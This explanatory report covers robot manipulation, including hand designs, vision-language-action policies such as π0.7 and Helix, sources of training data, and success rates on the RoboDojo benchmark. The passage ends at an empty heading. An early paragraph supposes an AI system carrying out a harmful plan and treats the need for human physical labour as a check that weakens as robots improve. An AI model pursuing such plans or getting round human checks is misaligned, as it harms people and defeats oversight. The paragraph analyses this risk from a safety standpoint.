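# What robots can do with their hands, and the physical work that still needs people

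## What robot manipulation is and what counts as human labour

Robot manipulation is the branch of robotics concerned with changing the position or state of objects by touching them, for example by lifting a box, pushing a plug into a socket or folding a towel. Roboticists treat it separately from navigation, which is moving about without hitting things. They call manipulation dexterous when it needs fine control of contact, as in threading a shoelace or turning a screw between the fingertips. The problem is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks describes Heinrich Ernst's 1961 doctoral thesis at MIT on a computer-controlled arm and hand that could pick up and stack blocks.

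*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, by the industry's trade body, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), counts 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, more than 600,000 of them new that year. These robots aren't necessarily dexterous. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a task-by-task assessment for the research institute Epoch AI, points out that most of them repeat programmed motions or move under a person's control. Humanoid robots get most of the press but are far fewer. Companies sold only about 7,000 for industrial and professional use in 2025, and many of the buyers wanted them to produce training data, according to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*, a Romanian news report on the IFR's figures.

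The amount of work left to people matters for AI safety because software can already plan and communicate, but some harms also require physical work, such as carrying, assembling and installing things and keeping them running. If robots can't do that work, whoever is behind a harmful plan, whether a person or an AI system, needs people to do it, and those people can refuse, make mistakes or tell someone. This check weakens as robots need less help. Planning is a smaller obstacle than the physical work. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson says that when making tea, putting the steps in order is easy, and picking up the teapot and filling it is the hard part.

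### Grippers, hands and degrees of freedom

The tool mounted at the end of a robot arm is called an end-effector. It may be a welding gun, a spray gun or a gripper, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) defines as an end-effector for seizing and holding. The usual gripper has two parallel fingers that move together and apart. It dates from the mid-1960s, and Brooks says it is still the dominant robot hand. The other common type is a suction cup, which works so well on parcels that packaging has changed to suit it, and soft mailing bags are now easier to grab by suction than by any other method.

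Degrees of freedom are the independent ways in which something can move. A rigid object in space has six, three for position and three for orientation, so an arm needs at least six joints to put an object anywhere within reach at any angle. A two-finger gripper adds one more, the width of its opening. The fullest models of the human hand have 20 to 25 degrees of freedom, according to *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of how robots learn from human correction.

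Robot hands are approaching that count. Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, finds that the leading models are converging on 20 to 22 "active" degrees of freedom, meaning ones that the controller can move independently. The word matters when reading a sales sheet, because some vendors count every joint, including those that merely follow another. One widely used hand has 12 by the generous count and 6 by the strict one. (ISO would rather nobody used the term for robots at all: ISO (2025), a draft revision of the vocabulary, advises against it, to no visible effect.)

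Extra fingers let a robot hand do more but make it harder to control. *The Developments and Challenges towards Dexterous and Embodied Robotic Manipulation* (2025) explains that a two-finger gripper touches an object in few places and can't rotate it within the grasp or handle many tools. But every added joint enlarges the set of possible movements that a learning program has to search, and every contact point adds forces that are hard to predict. Brooks wrote in 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Pei cites Chinese market trackers that expect shipments of robot hands to rise from about 19,000 in 2025 to 70,000 in 2026. A hand with 22 degrees of freedom now costs about $6,500, while the older Shadow hand costs more than $100,000. But shipments don't show that the fingers last, and Pei still finds little evidence on long-term reliability.

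The number of joints in a hand doesn't measure its dexterity either. *A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands* (2026) traces the idea of dexterity through medicine, where it came to mean coordinated movement that gets a task done quickly and adapts when conditions change. Holding a fixed grip, however good, doesn't demonstrate this ability. Pei reports that cheap hands can now form all 33 grips in the standard catalogue, so the catalogue no longer separates good designs from poor ones.

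### Why touching is harder than moving about

Rivière and Denain write that a robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. In navigation, small errors rarely matter and there are no contact forces to manage. Behaviour developed in simulation also carries over to reality more reliably than it does in manipulation.

Contact forces are the least intuitive of these. If an arm that gives like a spring, with a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, overshoots the surface of an object by 2 mm, it presses with 20 newtons, roughly the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. The same error would be too small to notice in a robot moving down a corridor. Gripping also requires the right force. Two fingers that hold a glass of weight W from the sides must each squeeze with at least W/2μ, where μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and glass. For a 300-gram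 glass, that is about 3 newtons when μ is 0.5, and more than 7 when the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.2. The glass slips if the fingers squeeze with less than this and may break if they squeeze with far more, and the robot has no direct way of knowing μ before it touches the glass.

Manipulation tasks also differ in the precision they require. Holson, in a passage that Brooks quotes, guessed from videos that learned robot skills were precise to about 1 to 3 cm, which is enough for handling towels but not for inserting plugs. Soft objects are difficult for a different reason, because they can take so many shapes. A wooden block rests on one of six sides, while a towel can bunch up in any number of ways. The hand also tends to hide the point where it touches the object. People work around this by feel. The human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, according to Fortune (2025), and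 most robots have nothing like them.

Roboticists disagree about whether robots need to sense force or touch. Brooks thinks that robots trained on video without either will not become dexterous. Holson, who works with Brooks, thought much the same when he set 15 household challenges for humanoids in September 2025, including opening a door with a key. He told Scientific American that within months the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them with cameras and no force sensing, and admitted he had wildly underestimated what cameras could do. This is real evidence against the strong form of Brooks's view, but it is weaker than the count of 11 suggests, because the robot's success rate across these tasks averaged only about 52%, according to Rivière and Denain.

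### Who or what is in control

A scripted robot repeats programmed motions in a setting that people have arranged for it, like the arm that welds the same joint on one car frame after another. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot's movements from a distance, often by moving a second arm that the robot copies. An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and works out its own movements, with nobody steering it during the task. ISO's definition of a robot requires some degree of autonomy, so it classes a teleoperated arm as a "robotic device". Companies don't follow this distinction in their videos, and teleoperated and autonomous robots look identical on film. Rivière and Denain had to judge for themselves that a clip of the household robot Neo watering plants was probably not autonomous.

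Most of the newer autonomous robots run on a policy, a learned program that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. One popular kind is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which builds on a model trained on images and text. The AI developer Anthropic describes VLAs as mapping camera images and an instruction directly to arm motions, and finds that language models handle objects far better through a VLA than when they control the arm themselves. Training this sort of policy takes a good deal of human work. In the method Holson describes, somebody teleoperates the robot through the task hundreds of times, and engineers then train a model on the recordings.

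### How to tell whether a robot can do a task

The basic measure is the success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the whole task by a criterion fixed beforehand. It is easy to confuse with a progress score, which gives partial credit. A robot that puts away four plates out of five and drops the last scores 80% on progress but fails the trial. Pei warns that published percentages mix the two measures. A careful test also counts interventions, the times when a person has to help, reset or take over. Even if the robot never fails, someone has to put the objects back before the next trial. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that text and image benchmarks don't need this step.

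Transfer means doing the task with objects, in places or on robots that were not part of training. Skills that look impressive in demonstrations often fail to transfer. Holson told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might be enough to make a skill fail, and that each step towards generality seems to take ten times as much data.

Rivière and Denain assess every task on four measures: reliability, speed compared with a person, cost (including operating constraints), and transfer. Speed concerns them least. They find that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, and argue that working 20 hours a day makes up for this, though that is true only at the faster end of the range. In 20 hours, a robot working at a third of human speed does nearly seven hours' worth of human work, close to a full shift, while one working at a tenth does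 only two.

From the four measures they sort tasks into five categories.

| Category | What it means |
|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task, and core abilities remain unproven even in controlled settings |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills exist under severe constraints, far from real-world use |
| Validated in lab | Most of the necessary abilities work with reasonable reliability in controlled settings, and real-world use is conceivable |
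| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in the real world, within a small area or a narrow scope |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value, and meet the field's standards of safety and quality |

Each task's rating reflects the robot that does it best, whatever its shape, and much of the evidence consists of developers' own demonstrations. The ratings therefore describe the most advanced robots as of February 2026, and a typical robot would do worse.

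### A step, a job, and a job with nobody there

Claims about robots often confuse three questions: whether a robot can do one step of a job, whether it can do the whole job, and whether the job can continue with no person involved. For example, a Berkeley robot that helps build a simple IKEA shelf does only part of the job, because it positions the planks precisely but a human drives in every screw.

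Long jobs are also harder because each step is another chance to fail. If a robot gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, it finishes the job without a mistake in about 60% of attempts (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per step, that rises to about 90%. This assumes that mistakes are independent and can't be corrected. The estimate is about right when the robot can't recover, as with a dropped egg, but too low when it can try again, as with a dropped towel.

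A robot can do the whole job and still depend on people, so even the top category in the table does not imply that the building is empty. Remaining human labour is the human time that a task still takes once a robot does part of it, and it comes in several kinds.

Human labour begins with setup, which includes recording demonstrations, arranging the workspace and bringing the machine to the job. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from containers by itself, but an employee has to move it to the right place. Supply is the work of delivering materials in a form the robot can handle. In demonstrations of the cooking robot Zippy, people had already peeled and cut the ingredients, which is a fair part of the cooking. Supervision is ordinary enough to be part of ISO's definition of an operator, a person who starts, monitors and stops the robot. The labour per task depends on how many robots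 one person watches, which may be one or fifty.

Recovery from failure is the kind of human labour most directly tied to reliability figures. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stows warehouse goods, calls for a person when it can't handle an item. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots of this type succeed more than 99% of the time, possibly 99.9%. If every failure needs a person, a robot that handles 5,000 items a day would call for help 50 times at 99% and 5 times at 99.9%. People give some of this help remotely. Loki Robotics, whose cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses, says that many unusual situations required teleoperation.

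Maintenance is the easiest kind of human labour to overlook, because demonstrations end before anything wears out. Pei lists one open-source hand that ran 10,000 cycles without failure and a commercial one whose maker claims more than 300,000 grasps. At ten grasps a minute, 20 hours a day, the test covers less than one day of work and the maker's claim covers more than 25 days. A hand may last well beyond these figures, but someone has to repair or replace it when it fails. A customer who rents robots as a service can leave repairs to the supplier's technicians.

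## How a robot turns sight and touch into hand movements

A robot that runs on a learned policy repeats a short cycle throughout a task. It takes in camera images, its joint angles and an instruction such as "fold the shirt", computes a short sequence of movements, carries out part of it and looks again. Some robots also use touch sensors, but some of the most capable have none.

*π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a model that Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026. The model uses images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, to compute 50 steps of movement, which last one second on an arm that takes 50 commands a second. Each step is a target position, and a simple controller calculates how hard the motors must push to reach it. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps before it switches to a newly computed sequence. Computing a sequence takes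 38 to 127 milliseconds. The arm keeps moving during that time, so the training includes artificial delays to teach the model to join each sequence smoothly to the last.

Roboticists call such a sequence an action chunk. Chunks reduce the number of decisions the robot makes, since a minute of work contains 3,000 steps but only 120 to 200 chunks. They also make the robot slow to react. If a glass slips just after a 25-step chunk begins, the robot can't change its plan for half a second, long enough for the glass to fall 1.2 metres.

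### A slow model and a fast one

Models that are large enough to interpret a scene and an instruction are usually too slow for fine control. *Helix*, a VLA from the US humanoid robot maker Figure, divides the work between two networks. A model with 7 billion parameters processes the scene 7 to 9 times a second and condenses what matters for the task into a list of numbers. A much smaller model, with 80 million parameters, combines the latest list with fresh images and joint positions and sends commands 200 times a second to control 35 degrees of freedom in the fingers, wrists, torso and head. If another robot moves a bag slightly while handing it over, the small model can adjust the reach without waiting for the large one. Both models run on two low-power processors inside the robot.

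The first Helix used only images and joint positions. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a successor with cameras in the palms, for when the fingers hide an object from the head camera. Its fingertip sensors can detect a force of 3 grams. Helix 02 also controls the legs. A third network, running 1,000 times a second, handles balance and contact for the whole body, and Figure says it replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code.

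In Figure's main demonstration, the robot spends four minutes unloading and reloading a dishwasher, and closes a drawer with its hip when its hands are full. In other demonstrations, it unscrews a bottle cap and picks a single pill out of an organiser. Figure doesn't say how many times the robot attempted each task, so the demonstrations show that it can do them but not how often it succeeds.

### The mathematics of imitation

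The training data consist of moments from demonstrations. Each pairs an observation o, meaning the images and joint positions, with the chunk of movements A that followed. The policy also receives a prompt C. Training adjusts the network to make the demonstrated movements as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

loss = −average of log p(A | o, C)

This formula does not depend on whether the task succeeded, so a policy trained this way copies a clumsy demonstration as readily as a good one.

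Helix uses a simpler regression loss, which measures the distance between the predicted movement and the demonstrated one. If that distance is squared, as it usually is, the prediction with the lowest loss is the average of the demonstrations, which can be a bad movement. For example, if half the demonstrators reach around a mug 10 cm to the left and the other half 10 cm to the right, the average movement goes straight into the mug.

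The π models avoid this with flow matching, a technique from image generation that turns random noise into a plausible movement in several small steps. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, train it as follows. They take a demonstrated chunk A, draw random noise ε of the same size, and mix the two:

x = τA + (1 − τ)ε

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstrated movement). As τ increases, x moves in a straight line from ε to A with velocity A − ε. The network sees x, τ and the observation, but not A, and has to predict the velocity v:

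loss = average of ‖v(x, τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

The paper gives the target as ε − A, which has the wrong sign for its own procedure. For example, if the demonstrated action is a single number, 10, and the noise is −2, then the mixture at τ = 0.25 is 1 and the correct velocity, A − ε, is 12. Following that velocity for the remaining 0.75 adds 9, giving 10.

When the robot is working, there is no A to aim for, so the policy starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps, each time adding a tenth of the predicted velocity. In the mug example, noise that starts on the left becomes a movement to the left and noise that starts on the right becomes a movement to the right, so the policy picks one of the two routes instead of blending them.

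Each chunk takes more computation because it requires several passes through part of the network. π0.7 uses five steps instead of ten. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes starting from the robot's most recent movements instead of noise.

### How small errors grow

If a gripper closes 1 cm too far to the left, its cameras show a scene that differs slightly from the demonstrations, because the people who recorded them didn't miss. The next prediction is then a little less accurate, and the gripper drifts into a position even less like those in the demonstrations.

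Suppose a policy makes an error in one decision out of 1,000 and never recovers, so the error spoils every decision after it. Over T decisions, the expected number of spoiled ones is about 0.001 × T²/2. For the 120 decisions in a minute of work, that is about 7, compared with 0.12 for a policy that recovers immediately.

Black and colleagues note that clean demonstrations don't teach a robot to recover from mistakes, because they contain hardly any. So the researchers train their model, π0, first on a large, messy collection of recordings and then on a smaller, cleaner set. The model mostly imitates the clean style, but the messy recordings also give it examples of how to recover.

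Correction data address the problem more directly. A person watches the robot work and takes over when it starts to go wrong, and the recording shows how to recover from a position that the robot's own errors produced. Reinforcement learning needs less human supervision. The robot practises, and training makes movements that led to success more likely and those that led to failure less likely.

*π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence's announcement of its model of that name, describes how the company combined these methods. The company had already used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. It then added recordings of the specialists' practice to π0.7's training data. By the company's own measurements, the single general model matched the specialists' success rates and was faster at assembling boxes and folding the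 hardest laundry.

### What π0.7 adds to the prompt

A robot trained with the imitation loss also learns to copy any practice runs and failed attempts in its data. To address this, Ai and colleagues label the training examples. Besides the overall task, the prompt for each one can include the current subtask ("open the fridge door"), the length of the recording, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake in that segment. People assign the scores and mark the mistakes. When the robot is put to work, the prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a length shorter than about 85% of the recordings of that task.

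To test the labels, Ai and colleagues ranked their laundry recordings by quality and speed, then trained eight models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of them, training one with labels and one without on each set. Adding worse recordings kept improving the models trained with labels, but could make those trained without labels worse. A company that can use poor recordings to improve its robots gets more out of each hour its operators work, and out of the hours when robots practise alone.

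The prompt can also contain pictures of the goal. An instruction to open a fridge doesn't specify where to grip the handle, so a separate image model generates what the robot's cameras should see at the end of the subtask. π0.7 then finds movements that lead from the current view to the generated one, which is easier than working from the instruction alone. The training data showed food being moved from the fridge to the microwave but never the reverse. When tested on the reverse task, the robot succeeded reliably only with generated images. Generating a set of images takes 1.25 seconds on four data-centre processors, which is far more computing power than Helix has on board.

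In the company's most impressive result, π0.7 used generated images to fold T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms called the UR5e, succeeding 80% of the time. The company had no folding data from these arms and had collected most of its folding data on small, light ones. Operators of the small robot often tilted the gripper to grip the cloth, while π0.7 brought the larger arms straight down, which suits their position above the table.

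For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators teleoperated the same heavy arms. They averaged 375 hours of experience but had never folded a shirt with this robot. With three attempts each and no practice, they succeeded 80.6% of the time. (80.6% of 30 attempts isn't a whole number, so the published figures don't quite match.) The model had no practice either, so the comparison is fair to it, but it doesn't show how well people fold shirts with these arms after an afternoon's work. With only 30 attempts, the success rate is also uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. Every shirt started flat on the table, so the robot didn't have to untangle it.

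### Was the air fryer new?

Physical Intelligence also asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task the company had collected no demonstrations of. Given only that instruction, the robot made some false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, from opening the fryer to picking up the potato and closing the drawer. The company then used the spoken instructions from several such sessions to train a model to give such instructions. With that model instructing it, the robot performed about as well as it had with a human coach, and nobody had to teleoperate it.

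The company presents this as early evidence that the model recombines skills to solve new problems. It searched the training data and found that the closest matches were two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, plus material from DROID, a public dataset recorded with a different arm. It calls these episodes "quite different" from the test. The Decoder disagreed in *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, because the DROID clip shows an arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is the same task with a bottle in place of a potato.

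The Decoder's objection is sound, so the air fryer result is not clean evidence that the model can perform a skill absent from its training data. Ai and colleagues partly accept this. They write that it is hard to say which tasks are truly unseen in such a large dataset, but argue that generalisation consists of remixing familiar pieces. The shirt result is stronger evidence of transfer because the company knows which of its robots had folded laundry. Across the company's tests, success rates were often above 90% for tasks in the training data and 60 to 80% for new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

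The amount of human labour a task needs depends less on how new the task is than on how the robot is taught. A few sessions of spoken advice replaced a new set of teleoperated demonstrations. Someone still had to know how an air fryer works and explain it on the spot, but that takes far less time than giving demonstrations and requires no skill with the controls.

### Where the data come from

Language models learn from text that people wrote for other reasons. No comparable record of hand movements exists, so robot companies have to produce one, which they do in four main ways.

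| Source | What it records | What it lacks | Human labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The robot's own images and joint movements | Most of what a person would feel | An operator and a robot for every hour |
| Wearable devices | Close-up video and fine hand movements | The robot's own joints and their limits | One person for every hour, but no robot |
| Human video | Whole tasks in ordinary places | Forces and touch | A person with a camera, sometimes doing work they would do anyway |
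| Simulation | Every position and force in the simulated scene | Fully realistic friction and soft materials | Engineers to build the scenes, then very little per hour |

Teleoperation produces the most directly usable data and takes the most labour. Black and colleagues used about 10,000 hours of it for π0 and believed this was by far the largest experiment of its kind in 2024. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need five years to record that much, not counting the time needed to label recordings and repair arms. The workforce has since grown. Ai and colleagues place the ten operators in their shirt test in the top 2% by experience, which implies at least 500 operators.

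A new robot doesn't need a full dataset of its own. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) used only about 400 hours of data from the type of mobile robot it tested and took the rest of its training data from other robots and the web. In a test with unfamiliar objects, the model trained on all of this data succeeded 94% of the time. The rate fell to 74% without the web data and to 31% without recordings from stationary robots in other homes.

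Wearable devices let people collect data without a robot. Generalist AI, a US start-up, has people do manual tasks while wearing pincers that record their movements and what they see, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. By its own count in *GEN-1*, the company has more than half a million hours of this real-world data, equivalent to 250 years of full-time work for one person. Robotics and Automation News (2026) contrasts the approach with expensive teleoperation and adds that the company admits some tasks still fall short of production standards.

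Video of people may be even cheaper, but there is little evidence that it teaches robots hand skills. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a plan to film people in homes belonging to Brookfield, a property company with more than 100,000 of them. It reports that a robot trained only on such video could walk to a kitchen table on request, but navigation tolerates errors that would ruin a grasp.

Simulation has been most useful for whole-body balance and movement. Figure trained the third network of Helix 02 entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 virtual environments at once. The network learned to imitate over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion. The original Helix learned to use its hands from about 500 hours of teleoperation.

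China is building dedicated sites for this work. People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes one in the manufacturing city of Cixi, which opened in May 2026 with 40 robots and mock-ups of workplaces from nine local industries. Once fully running, it should produce more than 90 hours of effective training a day, or about two and a quarter hours per robot. Most of the day presumably goes on setup, resetting, repairs and failed recordings. If one person controls each robot, 90 hours would fill about eleven eight-hour shifts, not counting the people who do the other jobs. At this pace, the site would need about 15 years to match the half-million hours that Generalist claims.

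AI is also taking over some of this labour. Figure had a vision-language model watch clips of its robots and write the instruction that would have produced the action in each one, a job that human annotators would otherwise do.

### Hands, force and touch

A policy that copies an operator is also limited by what the operator can feel and do through the robot. Holson, quoted by Brooks, points out that operators have no good standard way to feel the forces at a robot's wrist and find it hard to do much with its fingers beyond opening and closing them. Physical Intelligence avoids the finger problem by fitting every robot in the π0.7 tests with a two-finger gripper.

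Researchers are trying to give operators some of this feeling back. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, a glove with a robot hand rigidly attached about 10 cm from the wearer's own hand. The wearer's fingers move the robot's fingers and feel the resistance at their joints, while sensors on the robot hand record touch.

Strength is a separate problem. Heavy industrial arms can lift more, but their inertia makes them awkward to teleoperate, so good demonstrations are expensive to record. If skills transfer between arms, as the shirt results suggest, companies can record demonstrations on light, cheap arms and use the learned skills on stronger ones. This would not strengthen the fingers, which Brooks considers too weak for industrial work.

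Collecting training data also wears out robot hands. Even if each hand lasts the 300,000 grasps that one manufacturer claims, recording a dataset the size of π0's at ten grasps a minute would wear out 20 hands. At about $6,500 each, they would cost $130,000, which is affordable for training because it is less than their operators' wages in a rich country. Factory work is harder on components because it goes on all day, and People's Daily lists durability and heat among the obstacles there.

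### Would more data be enough?

Brooks's main argument is that companies are collecting the wrong data. He writes that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to record each in a form that kept what mattered. Telephone engineers, for instance, had spent decades finding out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs. Nobody has established a way to record, store or play back touch, so a system that learns from video never receives the touch information that people rely on.

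Brooks's most vivid evidence is a pair of films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. The films support Brooks's view that touch matters for speed and ease, but she still lights the match using her vision and the feeling left in her muscles and the rest of her hand.

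The evidence since then is mixed. Brooks criticised Figure in September 2025 for relying on video of human hands. Figure's later system, Helix 02, uses fingertip sensors and palm cameras, and the company credits them with making the pill and bottle-cap tasks possible. Figure comes close to conceding his point for small objects that the hand hides. But π0.7 has no touch sensors, and its espresso task requires force to press down the coffee grounds and lock the filter holder into the machine. It may get some indication of force from its joints, since an arm that pushes against something stops short of its target. Like Holson's household challenges, this is evidence that Brooks underrated what robots can do without touch, but none of it shows that they can work as fast or as reliably as a person.

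Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing, because people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, whereas a policy goes straight from sensing to movement. The subtasks in π0.7 and the slow and fast networks in Helix already provide some of the structure he describes.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, argues in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) that robots are too far behind language models in training data to catch up by collecting demonstrations alone. In the abstract of a talk he gave at NYU, he converts the words and images used to train large vision-language models into time and gets something like 100,000 years. If these are round-the-clock years, they come to 876 million hours, about 1,750 times what Generalist claims to have.

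Generalist AI's *Beyond World Models* replies that the shortage of robot data is "not a long-term view". The trend offers some support, since the largest announced collections grew about fiftyfold between π0 in October 2024 and GEN-1 in April 2026, though collection also switched from teleoperated robots to wearables. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, says in a report carried by BusinessGhana that once a model starts to recombine skills, its abilities grow faster than the amount of data, but he offers no curve to support this. A better reason to doubt Goldberg's comparison is that VLAs start from models that have already learned from the web, so they may not need that much physical data, though nobody knows how much they do need.

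If robots needed anything like Goldberg's figure of 876 million hours, paying people to record it would be a poor way to get there, because it would take 438,000 people a year of full-time work. Goldberg proposes engineering robots that are good enough to sell now and letting them gather data as they work, which *How to Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) calls a "data flywheel". He is chief scientist of two robotics companies, so he has a stake in this answer, as Generalist has in its own. A fleet of 100,000 robots working 20 hours a day would record that much in under 15 months, with people needed only to keep them running. The plan's weakness is that working robots mostly repeat a few tasks. π0.7 did much worse on new tasks when Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their data than when they removed a random fifth, so an hour on a parcel line may teach a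 robot far less than an hour in an unfamiliar kitchen.

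## How often robots complete a task

Published success rates for robot manipulation in 2026 range from zero to 99%, and much of that spread comes from differences between the tests. For example, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model succeeded 94% of the time in the company's own trials with unfamiliar objects. In an independent test on real robots in July 2026, it completed 12.8% of its trials, the best result among the ten models tested.

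### Eighteen tasks on real robots

Researchers from universities in China, the US and elsewhere built the independent test, RoboDojo, to compare general-purpose manipulation policies. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested each policy on 18 tasks, six on each of three models of two-armed robot. The tasks include stacking bowls, hanging up mugs, plugging in a charger and capping a pen. Each policy attempted every task ten times, making 180 attempts in total. A non-profit foundation maintains the leaderboard and keeps companies out of the official evaluation.

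Every policy had already been trained on the tasks in the test, using 100 demonstrations of each. Four operators had recorded these by teleoperating the robots, producing about an hour of recordings per task. The cameras and lighting stayed fixed. Before each trial, an evaluator arranged the objects to match a transparent picture of the intended starting layout, shown over the live camera view. The robot then had one and a half times as long as a slow demonstration had taken, unless the evaluation manager stopped it to protect the equipment. Three people independently scored the video of each trial under a double-blind protocol.

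π0.5 succeeded in 23 of its 180 trials. The next-best model, InternVLA-A1, managed 13, and a model called DM0 never completed anything. Human experts who teleoperated the same robots succeeded every time, so the arms and grippers are capable of all 18 tasks. (Each expert had more than 1,500 hours of practice and had helped to record the training data, so they were hardly typical operators.)

Success rates varied widely between tasks. π0.5 got 11 of its 23 successes from stacking bowls and standing bottles upright, and it never completed seven of the tasks. All ten policies failed every time they tried to plug in the charger or cap the pen, across 100 total attempts at each task. None earned partial credit on the charger.

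Elsewhere, partial credit was common. π0.5 had an average progress score of 22.9 out of 100, well above its success rate, because it often got partway through a task. When it had to fill a pen holder, it scored 28 for progress but never finished. Chen and colleagues write that DM0 often moved so erratically that people had to watch it closely or step in.

RoboDojo covers only part of the field. Developers have to release a model and its code to appear on the verified leaderboard, and the ten policies don't include π0.7, GEN-1, Helix or anything from Google DeepMind. π0.5 dates from 2025. The results therefore show what openly available models could do on 3 July 2026, when the team froze the rankings for the paper. The online leaderboard still changes as new models arrive.

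### What 180 trials can establish

If a robot succeeds in a share p of n independent trials, an approximate 95% interval for its underlying success rate is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For π0.5, this gives 12.8% plus or minus 4.9 percentage points. The formula is slightly inaccurate when successes are rare, and the more accurate Wilson interval gives about 9 to 18%.

That range is for π0.5 repeating the same 18 tasks. It doesn't account for which tasks were chosen, which matters more here because the success rate varied so much between tasks. Treating each task's rate as a single data point gives a range of about 4 to 21% for other tasks of the same general kind.

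The 5.6-point lead over InternVLA-A1 is also uncertain. Its standard error is about 3.2 points, so one round of testing can't firmly separate the two models. To check how much results vary between rounds, Chen and colleagues ran the whole test three times for three of the policies. The overall success rates had standard deviations of no more than 1.3 points, which suggests that the ranking is fairly stable. Rates for individual tasks varied much more. π0.5's success rate at storing things in a safe had a standard deviation of 23 points, which isn't surprising when each success in a round adds ten points to the rate.

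A perfect record needs a different calculation, since the formula above gives an interval of zero width. If a robot fails with probability q on each trial, it completes n trials without a failure with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for q gives roughly 3/n, the highest plausible failure rate given that record. A robot that has completed 300 trials in a row could still fail 1% of the time. To support a claim of a 99.9% success rate, it would have to complete about 3,000 in a row. Ten successes in a row, as in a typical demonstration, are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26% (3/n slightly overestimates the limit when n is this small).

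The same rule applies to tasks that no policy completes. The ten policies failed all hundred attempts with the charger, which suggests that, taken together, they would succeed less than 3% of the time.

### Moving the furniture in simulation

RoboDojo also has 42 simulated tasks, which take few enough resources to run that the team could test 30 policies, most of them 150 times per task. The best policy, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, averaged 8.80%, while three expert teleoperators working in virtual reality averaged 76.03%. The tasks fall into five groups, and a different policy may lead in each.

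| What the tasks test | Best policy | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Coping with changed scenes | 9.3% | 87.8% |
| Precision | 12.0% | 64.0% |
| Long sequences of steps | 14.9% | 74.3% |
| Remembering earlier events | 12.1% | 74.3% |
| New instructions | 1.7% | 79.8% |

Experts with more than 1,000 hours of practice at simulated teleoperation succeeded only 64% of the time on precision tasks, so some of the difficulty probably comes from the controls or from how the simulator models contact.

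The stronger policies scored much lower when the scene changed. The demonstrations for these 12 tasks all came from one standard scene. Half of the test trials used that scene, and the other half changed the background, lighting and target objects and added as many as 25 pieces of clutter. Hy-Embodied's progress score fell from 22.0 in the standard scene to 1.6 in the changed ones. The score of Spatial Forcing, the most robust of these policies, fell from 21.3 to 7.0. Spatial Forcing is a version of π0.5 with extra training in how objects are arranged in three dimensions. That training seems to help a little, since π0.5's own score fell further.

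The policies' training data included 100 recordings of simple pick-and-place movements in varied scenes, but that plainly wasn't enough to prepare them for the test. Because the lighting, clutter and objects all changed at once, the test can't show which change caused most of the failures.

Policies did even worse with new instructions. The eight tasks in this group had no demonstrations of their own, but each relied on skills found elsewhere in the training data. For example, a policy might have to pick up an object that no training task had asked for. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded about once in 60 attempts. Physical Intelligence reports much higher success rates, 60 to 80%, for π0.7 on new tasks, but π0.7 is a newer model and the company chose its own tests. RoboDojo's training may also explain part of the gap. A general model that trains on 21 hours of narrow demonstrations could lose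 some of its ability to follow other instructions, although this is speculation.

Chen and colleagues also examined how the policies failed. In one simulated task, the robot has to pass a key from one hand to the other, line it up with a lock and push it in. Many policies that failed at the handover or the alignment still made the insertion movement. They had learned the order of the movements without learning to check that each one had worked. A person who drops a key picks it up again. How long a robot can work before someone has to help depends largely on how well it recovers from mistakes like this.

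### Two other ways to compare policies

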